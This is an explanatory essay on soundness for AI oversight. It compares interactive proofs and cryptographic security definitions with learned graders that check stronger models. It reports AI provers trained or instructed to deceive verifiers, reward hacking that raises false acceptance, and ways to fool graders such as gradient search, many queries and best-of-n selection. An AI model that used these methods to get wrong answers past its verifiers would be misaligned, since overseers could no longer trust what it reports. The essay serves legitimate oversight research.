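# What soundness means for AI oversight tested against provers of limited strength

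## A weak verifier checking a stronger AI

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not do alone or would find impractical to check in full. Usually, an AI model called the prover makes a claim and argues for it, and a person or weaker model called the verifier decides whether to accept it. A verifier is sound if no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with small probability. In practice, developers test soundness by having a model try to fool the verifier and counting how often it succeeds. But that model has limits, and the verifier may later have to judge claims from a stronger AI.

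The weaker party does the judging because the stronger party's answers are the ones in doubt. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) give the example of training a language model to determine from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has violated. The model answers yes or no for each law. A human expert could check the answers by reading all the pages, but that is a lot of reading for a single training label. Another powerful model could read them instead, but then somebody would have to vouch for that model. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* that many approaches to training safe AI rely on humans or weaker systems supervising more capable ones, and it invites theorists to work out when such schemes succeed and how large their errors can get.

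Strong verifiers are also expensive to use, since a verifier may have to judge every answer a model produces during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites the expense as part of the reason developers still commonly use weak ones.

### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists had a theory of this arrangement decades before anyone applied it to language models. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) described a verifier with modest computing power that questions a prover with unlimited power. The standard formal notion of a proof at the time covered proofs that can be "written down in a book", which the reader checks alone. The paper extended this to proofs that can be "explained in class", where the listener can interrupt. The verifier may choose its questions at random,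 but must accept a tiny chance of error.

Such a system, called an interactive proof, must meet two conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover can get true claims accepted. Soundness means that no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with small probability.

One of their examples shows how a weak verifier can check a stronger prover. A number is a square modulo 7 if it is the remainder when you divide some square number by 7. The nonzero squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a square modulo 7. The verifier secretly picks a random number *r* from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the verifier sends the prover the remainder when *r*² is divided by 7. If it lands tails, the verifier sends the remainder for 3*r*² instead. The prover then has to say how the coin landed. Heads always gives 1, 2 or 4, and tails always gives 3,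 5 or 6, so a prover that can recognise squares modulo 7 is right every time.

Now suppose the prover falsely claims that 2 is not a square. Heads still gives 1, 2 or 4. Tails gives the remainder of 2*r*², which is also 1, 2 or 4, each equally often, so the message reveals nothing about the coin and the prover can only guess. The chance that it guesses twenty tosses in a row correctly is below one in a million. The verifier could list the squares itself for a number as small as 7, but the protocol is meant for very large numbers whose factors the verifier does not know. Goldwasser and colleagues knew of no efficient way to tell squares from non-squares for such numbers.

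The argument for this protocol is about what the message contains, so it holds for every prover, including ones nobody has built. It therefore didn't require testing the protocol on a selection of dishonest provers. The verifier only has to trust its own coin flips, and need not trust the prover or know what kind of machine it is.

### Written-down and learned verifiers

That argument was possible because the verifier's rule is written down, so anyone can read what the verifier sends and when it accepts. Lean is a modern verifier of the same kind for mathematics. It is a programming language whose small trusted core, the kernel, checks formal proofs.

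A written-down rule needs a claim that fits it, though, and most claims people care about don't. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) consider a strong AI that writes programs and a weaker, trusted one that has to decide whether each program does what the customer asked for. The request is in ordinary language and takes a good deal of knowledge about the world for granted. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that turning it into a specification for standard formal tools is impractical or impossible. Instead, people can often label example programs as right or wrong and train a model to reproduce the labels. The result is a learned verifier. Its rule for accepting programs came from data, and nobody can read that rule the way they can read the coin-tossing protocol.

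An explicit check can still be unsound. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), which concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mentions code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they leave out. It also describes a case in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The automatic check tested only whether a response labelled those examples correctly, and models trained on it often skipped the rule and listed the labels one by one.

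### The maths grader

One example is a model that grades written solutions to maths problems. It reads the problem and the solution and gives a score, and a solution that scores high enough counts as accepted. The claim is always "this solution is correct", so a false claim is a wrong solution presented as correct.

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) built such a grader for grade-school word problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small model to predict whether a larger model's solution was correct. A program labeled each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. The grader received only the problem and the solution as input.

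Grading competition proofs is harder. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain that comparing final answers is not enough, because flawed reasoning can reach the right number and a proof problem may have no number to compare. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). A grader trained on those scores then supplied the reward for a proof-writing model, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. So a learned grader can be good enough to train a very capable proof-writing model. But *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) points out that no answer parser, test suite or proof checker can decide whether a proof in ordinary language is correct, so a model does the grading and its errors become part of the training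 target.

The size of those errors depends on who wrote the solutions. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* cites an automatic grader whose marks correlate at 0.93 to 0.96 with human marks on one benchmark. Graders did much worse in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with subtle errors deliberately planted. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. The models surveyed stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. In a closer comparison of four models, all given the reference solution and grading in a single pass, three gave on average more than one point too many out of seven. The two studies measure agreement differently and 48 solutions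 is a small set, so their results should be compared with caution. Still, planted errors are the better guide to how a grader will perform when the author of a solution is trying to hide a flaw from it.

### Why accepted errors accumulate

Developers use verifiers mainly as training signals and as gates. A training signal supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that rewarded outputs become more likely. A gate determines which finished outputs people can use. Both uses select for outputs the verifier wrongly accepts, even if the prover has no intent to deceive.

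When a grader is used as a gate, even a low error rate can let through mostly wrong solutions if right ones are rare. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a very hard problem, one attempt is right, and the grader accepts it along with 1% of the wrong ones. About eleven solutions pass, and ten of them are wrong. Developers can make the gate stricter by requiring repeated approval. For their hardest problems, Shao and colleagues kept refining proofs until one passed all 64 separate gradings or the search ran out of rounds, and their experts confirmed that this worked well. But all 64 gradings came from the same model, and repetition mainly helps with mistakes that a grader makes occasionally. It does little about a flaw that the grader misses every time.

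When the verifier's decisions are used as a training signal, the mistakes also become more common, because reward reinforces them. Moya and colleagues start by observing that the reward depends only on whether the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts every correct solution, a prover that is correct 50% of the time and wrong but accepted another 10% of the time earns an average reward of 0.6. A version of the same prover that is correct 40% of the time and wrong but accepted 50% of the time earns 0.9, so training favours it.

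For a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, Moya and colleagues derive two effects that determine whether training drifts toward errors the verifier accepts. First, accepted errors contribute to the reward signal in proportion to their existing share of accepted answers, so they tend to reinforce themselves. Second, the change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may also make accepted errors either more or less likely relative to correct answers. If the sum of the two effects is positive, the share of errors among accepted answers rises along with the reward.

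The training log holds prompts, answers and verdicts, and it would look the same whether every accepted answer was correct or many were wrong. Moya and colleagues prove from this that no monitor working from the log alone can detect accepted errors. Somebody has to audit, which means finding out by other means whether a given accepted answer is right.

In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict Lean's verdicts because Lean was slow. This gave them an unusual chance to compare a learned verifier with a formal one on the same claims. Their default evaluator, a pair of models that both had to approve, matched Lean on 87.8% of 68,932 candidate proofs. They then used it to help reward a prover during training, while Lean supplied the verdict for the roughly 43% of proofs it could finish checking in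 time. The evaluator accepted 17.8% of the prover's invalid proofs at training step 25, 25.7% at step 125 and 28.9% at step 250. Among weaker evaluators, a single-model classifier accepted 74.1% of invalid proofs by step 250, and a much smaller model accepted 99.6%.

Part of the milder rise could be due to the prover improving, since its remaining mistakes may be only the subtler ones. It is hard to explain 99.6% that way. The best evaluator's errors did not ruin the training. The prover ended up solving 62.2% of test problems at the first attempt, compared with 62.4% for one that had learned from Lean alone. The result is less reassuring for soundness, because the 17.8% was accurate when measured but no longer held for the same evaluator after the same prover had trained for 225 more steps.

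The pattern also appears outside mathematics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with another model as the verifier, checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to mark as met and asked three stronger models whether the answers really met them. With a weak verifier, the share of these new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The three models' judgments are not ground truth, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, but a better verifier evidently reduces the problem a lot without eliminating it.

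### From a test to a claim about all provers

Ordinary training can find a grader's blind spots by accident, so a careful developer will want to search for them deliberately. One way is to use a red-team prover, a model trained or instructed to get false claims accepted. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the grader scored highly, and alternated between training the grader and training its opponents. One wrong solution that scored well had translated part of a word problem into the wrong equation.

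The test trains the red-team prover against a fixed grader on problems with known answers, then measures the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepts. A result of 2%, say, describes one prover, after a certain amount of training, on one set of problems. Soundness is a claim about every prover in some class, so a single prover that succeeds often enough refutes it, but one that fails leaves the rest of the class untested. After attacking their graders in several ways, Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that there is "no simple way" to check robustness against all the sneaky provers their definition covers.

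Random sampling closes only part of this gap. If a tester draws maths problems at random from a large pool, the result on a thousand of them is a fair guide to the next thousand from the same pool with the same prover. But the provers used in testing are not a random sample. The red team is whatever a developer had the time, money and skill to train, and the deployed prover, whose solutions the grader will judge in use, may be a later and stronger model trained for a long time against that grader's score. The coin-tossing protocol avoids this problem because its proof doesn't depend on how capable the prover is, but a learned grader has no such proof.

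A developer who says that a grader is sound should specify which provers the statement covers, which false claims it covers, and what evidence supports it. The statement may cover only the handful of provers in the test, every model of a certain kind, every program that runs in reasonable time, or every conceivable prover. It may cover most wrong solutions of the sort that turned up in testing, or every false claim, including the rare one that a strong prover would search for. The evidence may be a count from an experiment, a mathematical proof, or a proof that rests on an unproved assumption.

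## Soundness against every prover and against efficient provers

Cryptographers have two standard definitions of soundness. Statistical soundness holds against every prover, whatever its computing power. Computational soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, so a powerful enough prover might still fool the verifier every time.

### Statistical soundness

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the statistical definition in its usual form. A verifier has soundness error at most δ if, for every false claim *x* and every prover *P*,

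Pr[the verifier accepts *x* after exchanging messages with *P*] ≤ δ.

The probability is over the verifier's coin tosses. The verifier's rule is fixed first and is public. An opponent who has studied the rule then picks the false claim and the prover's strategy, constrained only by having to choose before the verifier tosses its coins. So δ has to hold for the worst claim and the worst prover, not just on average.

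The coin-tossing protocol for squares modulo 7 meets this definition. So does a check that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, in which the prover claims that *C* is the product of two *n* by *n* matrices *A* and *B*. The verifier sets each entry of a vector *x* to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, then computes *Cx* and *A*(*Bx*) and accepts if they are equal.

Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims that the last entry is 51. If the verifier's vector is (0, 1), the prover's matrix gives (22, 51) and the real calculation gives (22, 50), so the verifier rejects. If the vector is (1, 0), both give (19, 43), so the verifier accepts the wrong product. Two of the four possible vectors expose the error.

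No prover can make a false product pass a round with probability above 1/2. If *C* is wrong, the difference between *C* and the true product has some nonzero entry *d*, say in column *j*. With every coin fixed except the one for column *j*, multiplying the difference by *x* gives some number *s* in the row containing *d* if the remaining coin is 0, and *s* + *d* if it is 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one of the coin's two equally likely results exposes the error. The argument doesn't depend on how the prover came up with *C*. The chance that a false product passes 20 rounds with fresh coins is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

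The example also shows why the verifier must flip its coins after the prover makes its claim. A prover that knew the vector would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column. A verifier that reused one vector for every claim would therefore have a soundness error of 1, even though it did the same calculation.

Checking the product takes much less computation than finding it. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of checking take about 60 million steps. Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) describes a version that needs only one round. All arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, and the verifier picks one random number *r* and uses the vector (1, *r*, *r*², ...). For *n* by *n* matrices, a wrong row passes only if *r* is a root of a certain polynomial, which has at most *n* − 1 roots, so the soundness error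 is at most (*n* − 1)/*p*. With *n* = 1,000 and a prime near 10¹⁸, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁵.

### Proofs and arguments

A protocol with statistical soundness is called a proof system, and one with only computational soundness is called an argument system. *Sorting out zero-knowledge* (Brassard and Crépeau, 1990) promoted the second name to clear up an apparent contradiction. Other researchers had shown that protocols that reveal nothing except that the claim is true could not exist for a large class of problems unless a widely held belief in complexity theory was wrong. Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau had nevertheless published such a protocol. Both results were correct, because the impossibility result concerned protocols that withstand unlimited provers, while the published protocol withstood only provers unable to solve a particular problem in number theory.

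Brassard and Crépeau call a protocol an argument if the verifier's confidence rests on an assumption. Usually the assumption is that some problem is hard to compute, but it can also be that two provers cannot talk to each other during questioning. They say arguments like their own have a practical advantage because the prover has to break the assumption while the protocol is running, so an attack that takes months on a supercomputer comes too late.

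Accepting an assumption lets the verifier check claims with fewer resources. Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how a prover could convince a verifier with far less communication than sending an ordinary proof would take. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) built on Kilian's construction to produce a single short string that anyone can check. It is widely believed that an efficient verifier can also check more kinds of claims this way than with any proof system. Chen and colleagues design both proofs and arguments for AI oversight, and their arguments also require shorter exchanges than their proofs.

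Micali acknowledges that false statements may have strings that pass the check, but such strings should be practically impossible to find. A passing string therefore convinces the verifier only if the verifier believes that whoever produced it had limited computing power. For AI oversight, this means that the same accepted answer is weaker evidence when it comes from a stronger prover, whereas under statistical soundness the prover's strength makes no difference.

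### A commitment that could be opened falsely

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256-bit digests. A prover can commit to an answer by sending the digest of the file that contains it and revealing the file later. The verifier can ask questions before the file is revealed, and the prover should not be able to change the file to suit them. The verifier then recomputes the digest from the revealed file and accepts if it matches the one sent earlier. Kilian's and Micali's constructions use trees of such digests.

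The false claim here is "this is the file I committed to". A prover could get it accepted if it had a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same digest. Collisions must exist because there are 2²⁵⁷ strings of 257 bits and only 2²⁵⁶ digests. A prover with unlimited computing power could search until it found a collision, so the commitment is not statistically sound.

A limited prover can use the generic method, which works on any hash function. It computes the digests of many different files and looks for two that match. With *q* files there are about *q*²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching, so a match becomes likely at around 2¹²⁸ files. Hashing that many files at a trillion per second would take roughly 800 million times the age of the universe.

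Convincing false proofs exist under computational soundness, and the guarantee is that nobody can find them. That guarantee depends partly on what people and machines know how to do, which changes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. According to Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the attack lowers the security of one version from a target of 128 bits to at most 108, so breaking it takes less than a millionth of the work the designers intended. The attack remains impractical for that version. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, according to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), and its designers have since withdrawn it from the US standards process.

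Some schemes fail more simply. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published constructions and found eight that did not meet their stated claims. One was a commitment scheme that a prover could open to any message at all. SHA-256 has held up better. A technology officer at the security company Tenable, quoted by 南 (2026), in *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试*, said there was no public evidence that AI speeds up brute-force search against it. (The remark was about matching one given digest, which is harder than finding any two files that collide.)

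### The security parameter

Designers of an argument system can make cheating harder, without adding much work for honest users, by increasing the security parameter, *k*. In a hash commitment, *k* is the length of the digest, and every two extra bits double the work of the generic search. Going from 256 to 512 bits raises the search from 2¹²⁸ evaluations to 2²⁵⁶ but only doubles the length of the digest the prover sends.

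Cryptographers call a prover efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it stays below some fixed power of *k*, such as *k*¹⁰. They call a probability negligible if, as *k* grows, it eventually falls below 1/*k*ᶜ for every fixed *c*. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible but 1/*k*¹⁰⁰ is not, even though 1/*k*¹⁰⁰ is smaller until *k* is nearly 1,000. Negligible is defined this way because an efficient prover can try many times. If each attempt has a negligible chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k*¹⁰ attempts succeeds is still negligible. A success rate of 1/*k*¹⁰⁰ gives no such protection, because a prover can make *k*¹⁰⁰ attempts and still count as efficient.

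Computational soundness says that every efficient prover has at most a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) states this in terms of the claim's length. For every efficient prover, there is a negligible function of the length that bounds the prover's chance of success on every false claim. Because the bound can depend on the prover, a better prover's chance of success may stay high until the claims are much longer. *State of the Art Report* (2023) requires only that the verifier reject every "sufficiently long" false claim at least half the time, and the length required can also depend on the prover.

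Definitions of this form describe what happens as *k* grows, but a real system runs at one value of *k*. A verifier could satisfy the definition even if some prover fools it every time at that value. For practical claims, cryptographers therefore use definitions that set explicit numerical limits on the prover's resources.

If a fixed hash function counted as collision-resistant only when no efficient program outputs a collision, no hash function would qualify. Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that some colliding pair exists, so a very short program that prints the pair also exists, even though people don't know which program it is.

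The usual solution is to change the order again. Theorists define a large family of hash functions, fix the attacking program, and only then draw one function from the family at random. Thaler explains that a collision stored in the program is then of little use, because it probably belongs to some other function. Chen and colleagues define computational soundness in the same way. A setup step draws random public parameters, the prover chooses a false claim after seeing them, and its chance of getting that claim accepted must be negligible.

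### What a trained network lacks

If the maths grader from the previous section has fixed weights and always gives the same solution the same score, its statistical soundness error is either 0 or 1. The error is 1 if even one wrong solution passes, because a prover that submits it succeeds with probability 1. If no wrong solution passes, the error is 0. Some graders give the same solution different scores on different runs, but a prover can then look for a wrong solution that passes on most runs.

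Limiting the prover's computing power makes no difference for a single fixed grader, for the reason Rogaway gave. If the grader accepts some wrong solution, there is a tiny program that prints that solution, and that program is an efficient prover. Both definitions therefore require that the grader accept no wrong solutions. OpenAI's grader of word problems failed both, since it accepted some wrong solutions from the sneaky provers.

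A developer could still claim that nobody will be able to find such solutions for a better grader. Nobody can claim more than that about SHA-256 either, but the claim about SHA-256 has support that the same claim about a trained network lacks.

One missing piece is a parameter that a developer could increase to make the grader harder to fool by a known amount, as a longer digest does for a hash function. There is also no family of ever-larger graders built to one design, so statements about what happens "as *k* grows" have no meaning here. Training the same network again from a new random start gives a different grader, which a developer could treat as a random draw from a family. This protects only against solutions that someone had stored before the draw, because the prover may train against the new grader's scores afterward.

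These gaps are not decisive by themselves. SHA-256 is also one fixed function, and Rogaway notes that the standards body never indicated that it drew the predecessor, SHA-1, at random from anything. More seriously, nobody has stated a reason why inputs that fool the grader should be hard to find. For a hash function, the digest length determines how much computation a generic search takes, and specialists around the world try to publish faster attacks. A grader's developers chose its weights to fit a set of labels and did not design it to be hard to attack. The method that trained it, making small adjustments that improve a score, also works for finding wrong solutions that score well. Ordinary training raised the false acceptance rate of the learned evaluator that stood in for Lean, even though nobody set out to fool it.

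A verifier can sometimes learn a rule that is hard to fool for a reason people can understand. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier network to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign, with help from a prover that always argued for yes. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a plus sign, and the verifier learned to look there. This rule is hard to fool because the prover has no plus sign to point to when the image doesn't contain one. Anil and colleagues also froze verifiers and optimised messages directly to convince them, and the protocol still worked. That is encouraging, but understanding why the intended rule is hard to fool doesn't show that the network follows it on every input. The paper's definition of soundness covers every prover in a chosen class and every input, and has no security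 parameter.

### Could verifier size or training serve as the parameter?

One reply is that developers can strengthen the verifier by making it larger or training it for more rounds against fresh red-team provers. Some evidence supports this, since the stronger verifiers did much better than the weaker ones both at standing in for Lean and at grading medical and science answers.

A security parameter has to do more than reduce errors, though. If *s* is the verifier's size, every prover whose running time is polynomial in *s* would need a success rate that falls faster than 1/*s*ᶜ for every constant *c*. A false acceptance rate that fell in proportion to 1/*s* would be welcome in practice, but it would not meet this requirement. A verifier 1,000 times larger would accept false claims at a thousandth of the rate, but an attacker whose budget had also grown 1,000 times could make 1,000 times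 as many attempts and get as many accepted as before.

Gradient search makes the comparison worse for the defender. An attacker with access to the weights can compute which small changes to an input raise its score, and each step takes only a few times as much computation as one verdict, whatever the verifier's size. Size would protect the verifier only if the number of steps needed rose steeply with it. That may be true for some kind of network, but it doesn't follow from the network being large.

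Errors in the labels may also limit how far the false acceptance rate can fall. Even the experts who labeled the olympiad solutions that contained planted errors did not fully agree with each other, and a larger network can learn to reproduce its labels more faithfully, including the mistakes. If the false acceptance rate levels off at 1% as the verifier grows, it is not negligible.

Anil and colleagues consider a game in which the verifier commits to its rule before the prover chooses a strategy and before either sees the problem. They prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is sound and an honest prover can convince it of every true claim. Training that reached equilibrium would therefore produce a sound verifier.

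The theorem assumes that some rule available to the verifier is complete and sound, and nobody knows whether this holds for a grader of written proofs. Equilibrium also requires the prover's best response, meaning the most successful strategy in the whole class, but a training run may find a weaker one. The theorem gives no rate either, so a developer can't use it to predict how much false acceptance will remain after 10 rounds or after 1,000. Measurements could partly show how false acceptance changes over rounds, provided the red team's budget grew along with the verifier. The developer could then forecast results for larger verifiers and stronger provers, but would still need a reason to believe that the trend continued beyond the largest ones tested.

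## How to state a prover's strength and its chance of success

A trained grader has a fixed size, so a useful soundness claim about it must give numbers for the resources a prover may use and how often it may succeed. Cryptographers state such claims as a game between an adversary and the system it attacks. Here the adversary is a prover that tries to get the grader to accept a false claim.

### The soundness game

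The game has five steps:

1. The developer fixes the verifier, including its weights, its instructions and the score it requires for acceptance.
2. The adversary spends its budget. It may compute for a limited time and, if the rules allow, submit trial solutions and see the verifier's scores.
3. The adversary chooses a claim, or a referee draws one at random from a stated source.
4. The adversary sends its argument, and the verifier accepts or rejects.
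5. The adversary wins if the claim is false and the verifier accepted it.

For the maths grader, the solution is part of the claim, so the referee can draw the problem, but the adversary still writes the wrong solution. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) treats numerical tasks the same way. The claim includes the proposed output and is false if that output is wrong.

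A prover's advantage is its probability of winning. The probability covers everything random in the game, including the draw of the problem, the prover's own sampling and any randomness in the verifier. (In many cryptographic games the adversary guesses a hidden bit, and its advantage is how much better it does than a coin toss. A prover has no such head start here, so the plain probability will do.)

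The soundness error is the largest advantage that any prover in the stated class has. A test measures one prover's advantage, so it can only show that the soundness error is at least that large. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) instructed a language model to defend wrong answers to difficult exam questions before a second model acting as verifier. Two versions of the deceptive prover succeeded in 6.1% and 9.1% of runs. Any class that contains both therefore has a soundness error of at least 9.1%, subject to sampling error, and it could be as high as 100%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two results do not bound every prover.

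The paper also proves a theorem that covers every prover strategy, but the theorem requires a known limit on how often each separate check passes a false claim. Randomly checking a conference schedule against fixed records has such a limit. If the schedule breaks one of its *J* requirements, checking one requirement at random finds the conflict with probability at least 1/*J*. Nobody knows a comparable limit for a language model that judges arguments.

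A verifier is (*t*, *q*, ε)-sound if no prover that uses at most *t* units of computation and *q* queries to the verifier wins with probability above ε. One verifier satisfies many such statements. For example, a grader might be sound at ε = 0.001 against provers limited to a thousand queries, but only at ε = 0.3 against provers limited to a million. A developer who reports only "0.1%" has left out the prover limits needed to interpret it.

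### Concrete and asymptotic security

Cryptographers call this explicit form concrete security. In the asymptotic form from the previous section, every polynomial-time prover has a negligible advantage as the security parameter grows. In *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, Rogaway recalls that cryptographers used to associate security proofs with asymptotic analysis and inefficient designs. His work with Mihir Bellare did much to change that.

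The difference matters in practice. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) showed this for cipher block chaining, a common way to encrypt long messages with a cipher that handles only short blocks. The adversary chooses pairs of messages, sees the encryption of one message from each pair, and tries to tell whether it is always the left one or always the right one. If it sees *n* blocks of *l* bits each, its advantage is at most twice the best advantage against the cipher itself, plus (*n*² − *n*)/2ˡ.

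With 64-bit blocks, 8 megabytes of encrypted data is about 2²⁰ blocks, and the second term is about 1 in 17 million. At 34 gigabytes, or 2³² blocks, the term reaches 1 and the bound no longer guarantees any security. The asymptotic statement is true in both cases because the term is negligible as the block length grows, but a user could not work out from it when to change the key.

Bellare and colleagues count queries separately from computation, even though each query also takes time, because samples from the real system are usually harder to get than extra local computation. The same holds for a grader that outsiders can reach only through an interface, since an attacker can rent more processors but the developer decides how many solutions the attacker may submit.

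*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a concrete claim about a language model. A developer proves what score a secret model gets on an auditor's test, having committed to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. The theorem bounds the probability that the auditor accepts a wrong score by a sum of statistical errors plus the advantage of an adversary with running time *t* against the discrete logarithm problem, a long-studied problem on which much of cryptography relies. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security, with the statistical errors below 2⁻²⁰⁹. The certificate proves only that the model gets this score on these texts, so the auditor still has to decide whether the score means anything.

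### What counts as strength

For an attack on a cipher, *t* and *q* describe most of what the attacker has. By convention, Bellare and colleagues include the length of the attacking program in *t*, so carrying an enormous table of precomputed results increases *t*. But an AI prover's weights come from an enormous computation done before the game began.

As a rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a solution of 1,000 tokens. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 30 billion times as many. If *t* included only the operations during the game, a well-trained prover and an untrained one of the same size would count as equally strong.

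Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, found the same gap in cryptography's own definitions, which count the computation needed to run an attack but ignore the computation needed to find it. One attack they describe on AES-128, a standard cipher, takes around 2⁸⁶ steps to run, far below the intended 2¹²⁸, but it relies on tables that take around 2¹²⁸ steps to prepare, so users needn't worry about it. Bernstein and Lange ask why cryptographers should be more concerned about an attack that takes 2⁶⁰ steps to run and 2³⁰⁰ to find than about one that takes 2⁷⁰ steps to run and no effort to find. They recommend counting both the computation to find an attack and the computation to run it.

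An AI prover's budget should include its training compute. But an attacker can often download a trained model, so that someone else has already done most of the preparation. A developer should therefore name the model that the red team started from and count only the further training as part of the budget.

The developer needs to describe the starting model's ability as well as its size. Two provers may have used the same amount of compute, but only one may be good enough at olympiad mathematics to hide a mistake where a grader is unlikely to look. The developer could report the share of problems the starting model solves honestly.

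Domain knowledge also includes knowledge of the grader, and neither *t* nor *q* measures that knowledge. If the red team's instructions list weaknesses that other people have found in similar graders, one line of advice may save the prover thousands of queries.

Access to the grader also makes a large difference. Some interfaces return only a verdict, while others return a score that shows the prover whether a rejected solution came close. An attacker who has the weights can run a private copy of the grader, so only computation restricts the attacker, even if *q* is limited.

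A prover that trains against a grader's score quickly makes many queries, because every sampled solution is a query. Kirchner and colleagues ran attacks of up to 8,000 training steps. At 500 solutions per step, a figure chosen only for illustration, the longest attack would make four million queries. Few interfaces would allow an outsider that many, but a developer who uses the grader as a training signal allows them to the deployed prover as part of training.

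### Repeated attempts

A developer also has to say how many attempts the prover gets at each claim. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001, this is about 1% for 10 attempts, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the developer would need a *p* of about 1 in 100,000.

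The interactive checks for six families of tasks in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* each have a soundness error below 2⁻²³, or about 1 in 8 million. In 1,000 attempts, a cheating prover has less than a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing even once.

A single submission has a 63% chance of success only if the prover can tell which attempt will work. A prover that can see scores before submitting can write 1,000 wrong solutions, have them all scored, and submit the best one. The developer sees only that submission, and the grader accepts it 63% of the time. A prover that can't see scores has to choose a solution blindly, and the grader accepts it 0.1% of the time. This prover could submit all 1,000 in turn, but the developer would notice the rejections and could lock it out after ten, limiting its chance of success to about 1%.

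Provers can fall between these cases. A prover that has learned to imitate the grader can rank its own attempts without querying the grader, and its success rate then depends on how good the imitation is.

In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* solutions and the developer's system keeps the one that the grader scores highest. Kirchner and colleagues tested graders this way with up to 2,560 solutions per problem, half of them right and half wrong. If each of 1,280 wrong solutions had an independent 0.001 chance of passing, 72% of batches would contain at least one that passed. A right solution might still outscore it, and in their experiment graders from later rounds of training picked right solutions more often. But a developer can learn little about a system that selects from thousands of solutions from the false acceptance rate for single solutions.

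The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they may not be. If a grader always gives the same solution the same score, resubmitting that solution doesn't improve the prover's chances. A measured rate of 0.001 could also mean that every attempt succeeds on one problem in a thousand and none succeeds on the rest. A thousand attempts at one randomly drawn problem would then produce a success 0.1% of the time, while single attempts at a thousand randomly drawn problems would produce at least one success 63% of the time. Testers can check for this by sampling many attempts at each problem and reporting the results for each separately.

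### The hard-coding problem

The definition of (*t*, *q*, ε)-soundness is almost useless for a trained grader because it covers every prover within the budget, including provers that nobody knows how to build.

The tiny program from the previous section, which prints a hard-coded wrong solution that the grader accepts, is a problem for this definition. If the grader's scores never vary and the adversary chooses the problem, this program has an advantage of 1. So a grader with a single blind spot is not (*t*, *q*, ε)-sound for any ε below 1, even with *q* = 0 and *t* just large enough to print the solution, and whether or not any red team has found the blind spot.

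Barak and Pass make the same point in *On the Possibility of One-Message Weak Zero-Knowledge* about single-message proofs checked by a verifier that uses no randomness. A verifier that asks random questions is better protected, because an answer stored in advance has to fit a question that had not yet been chosen.

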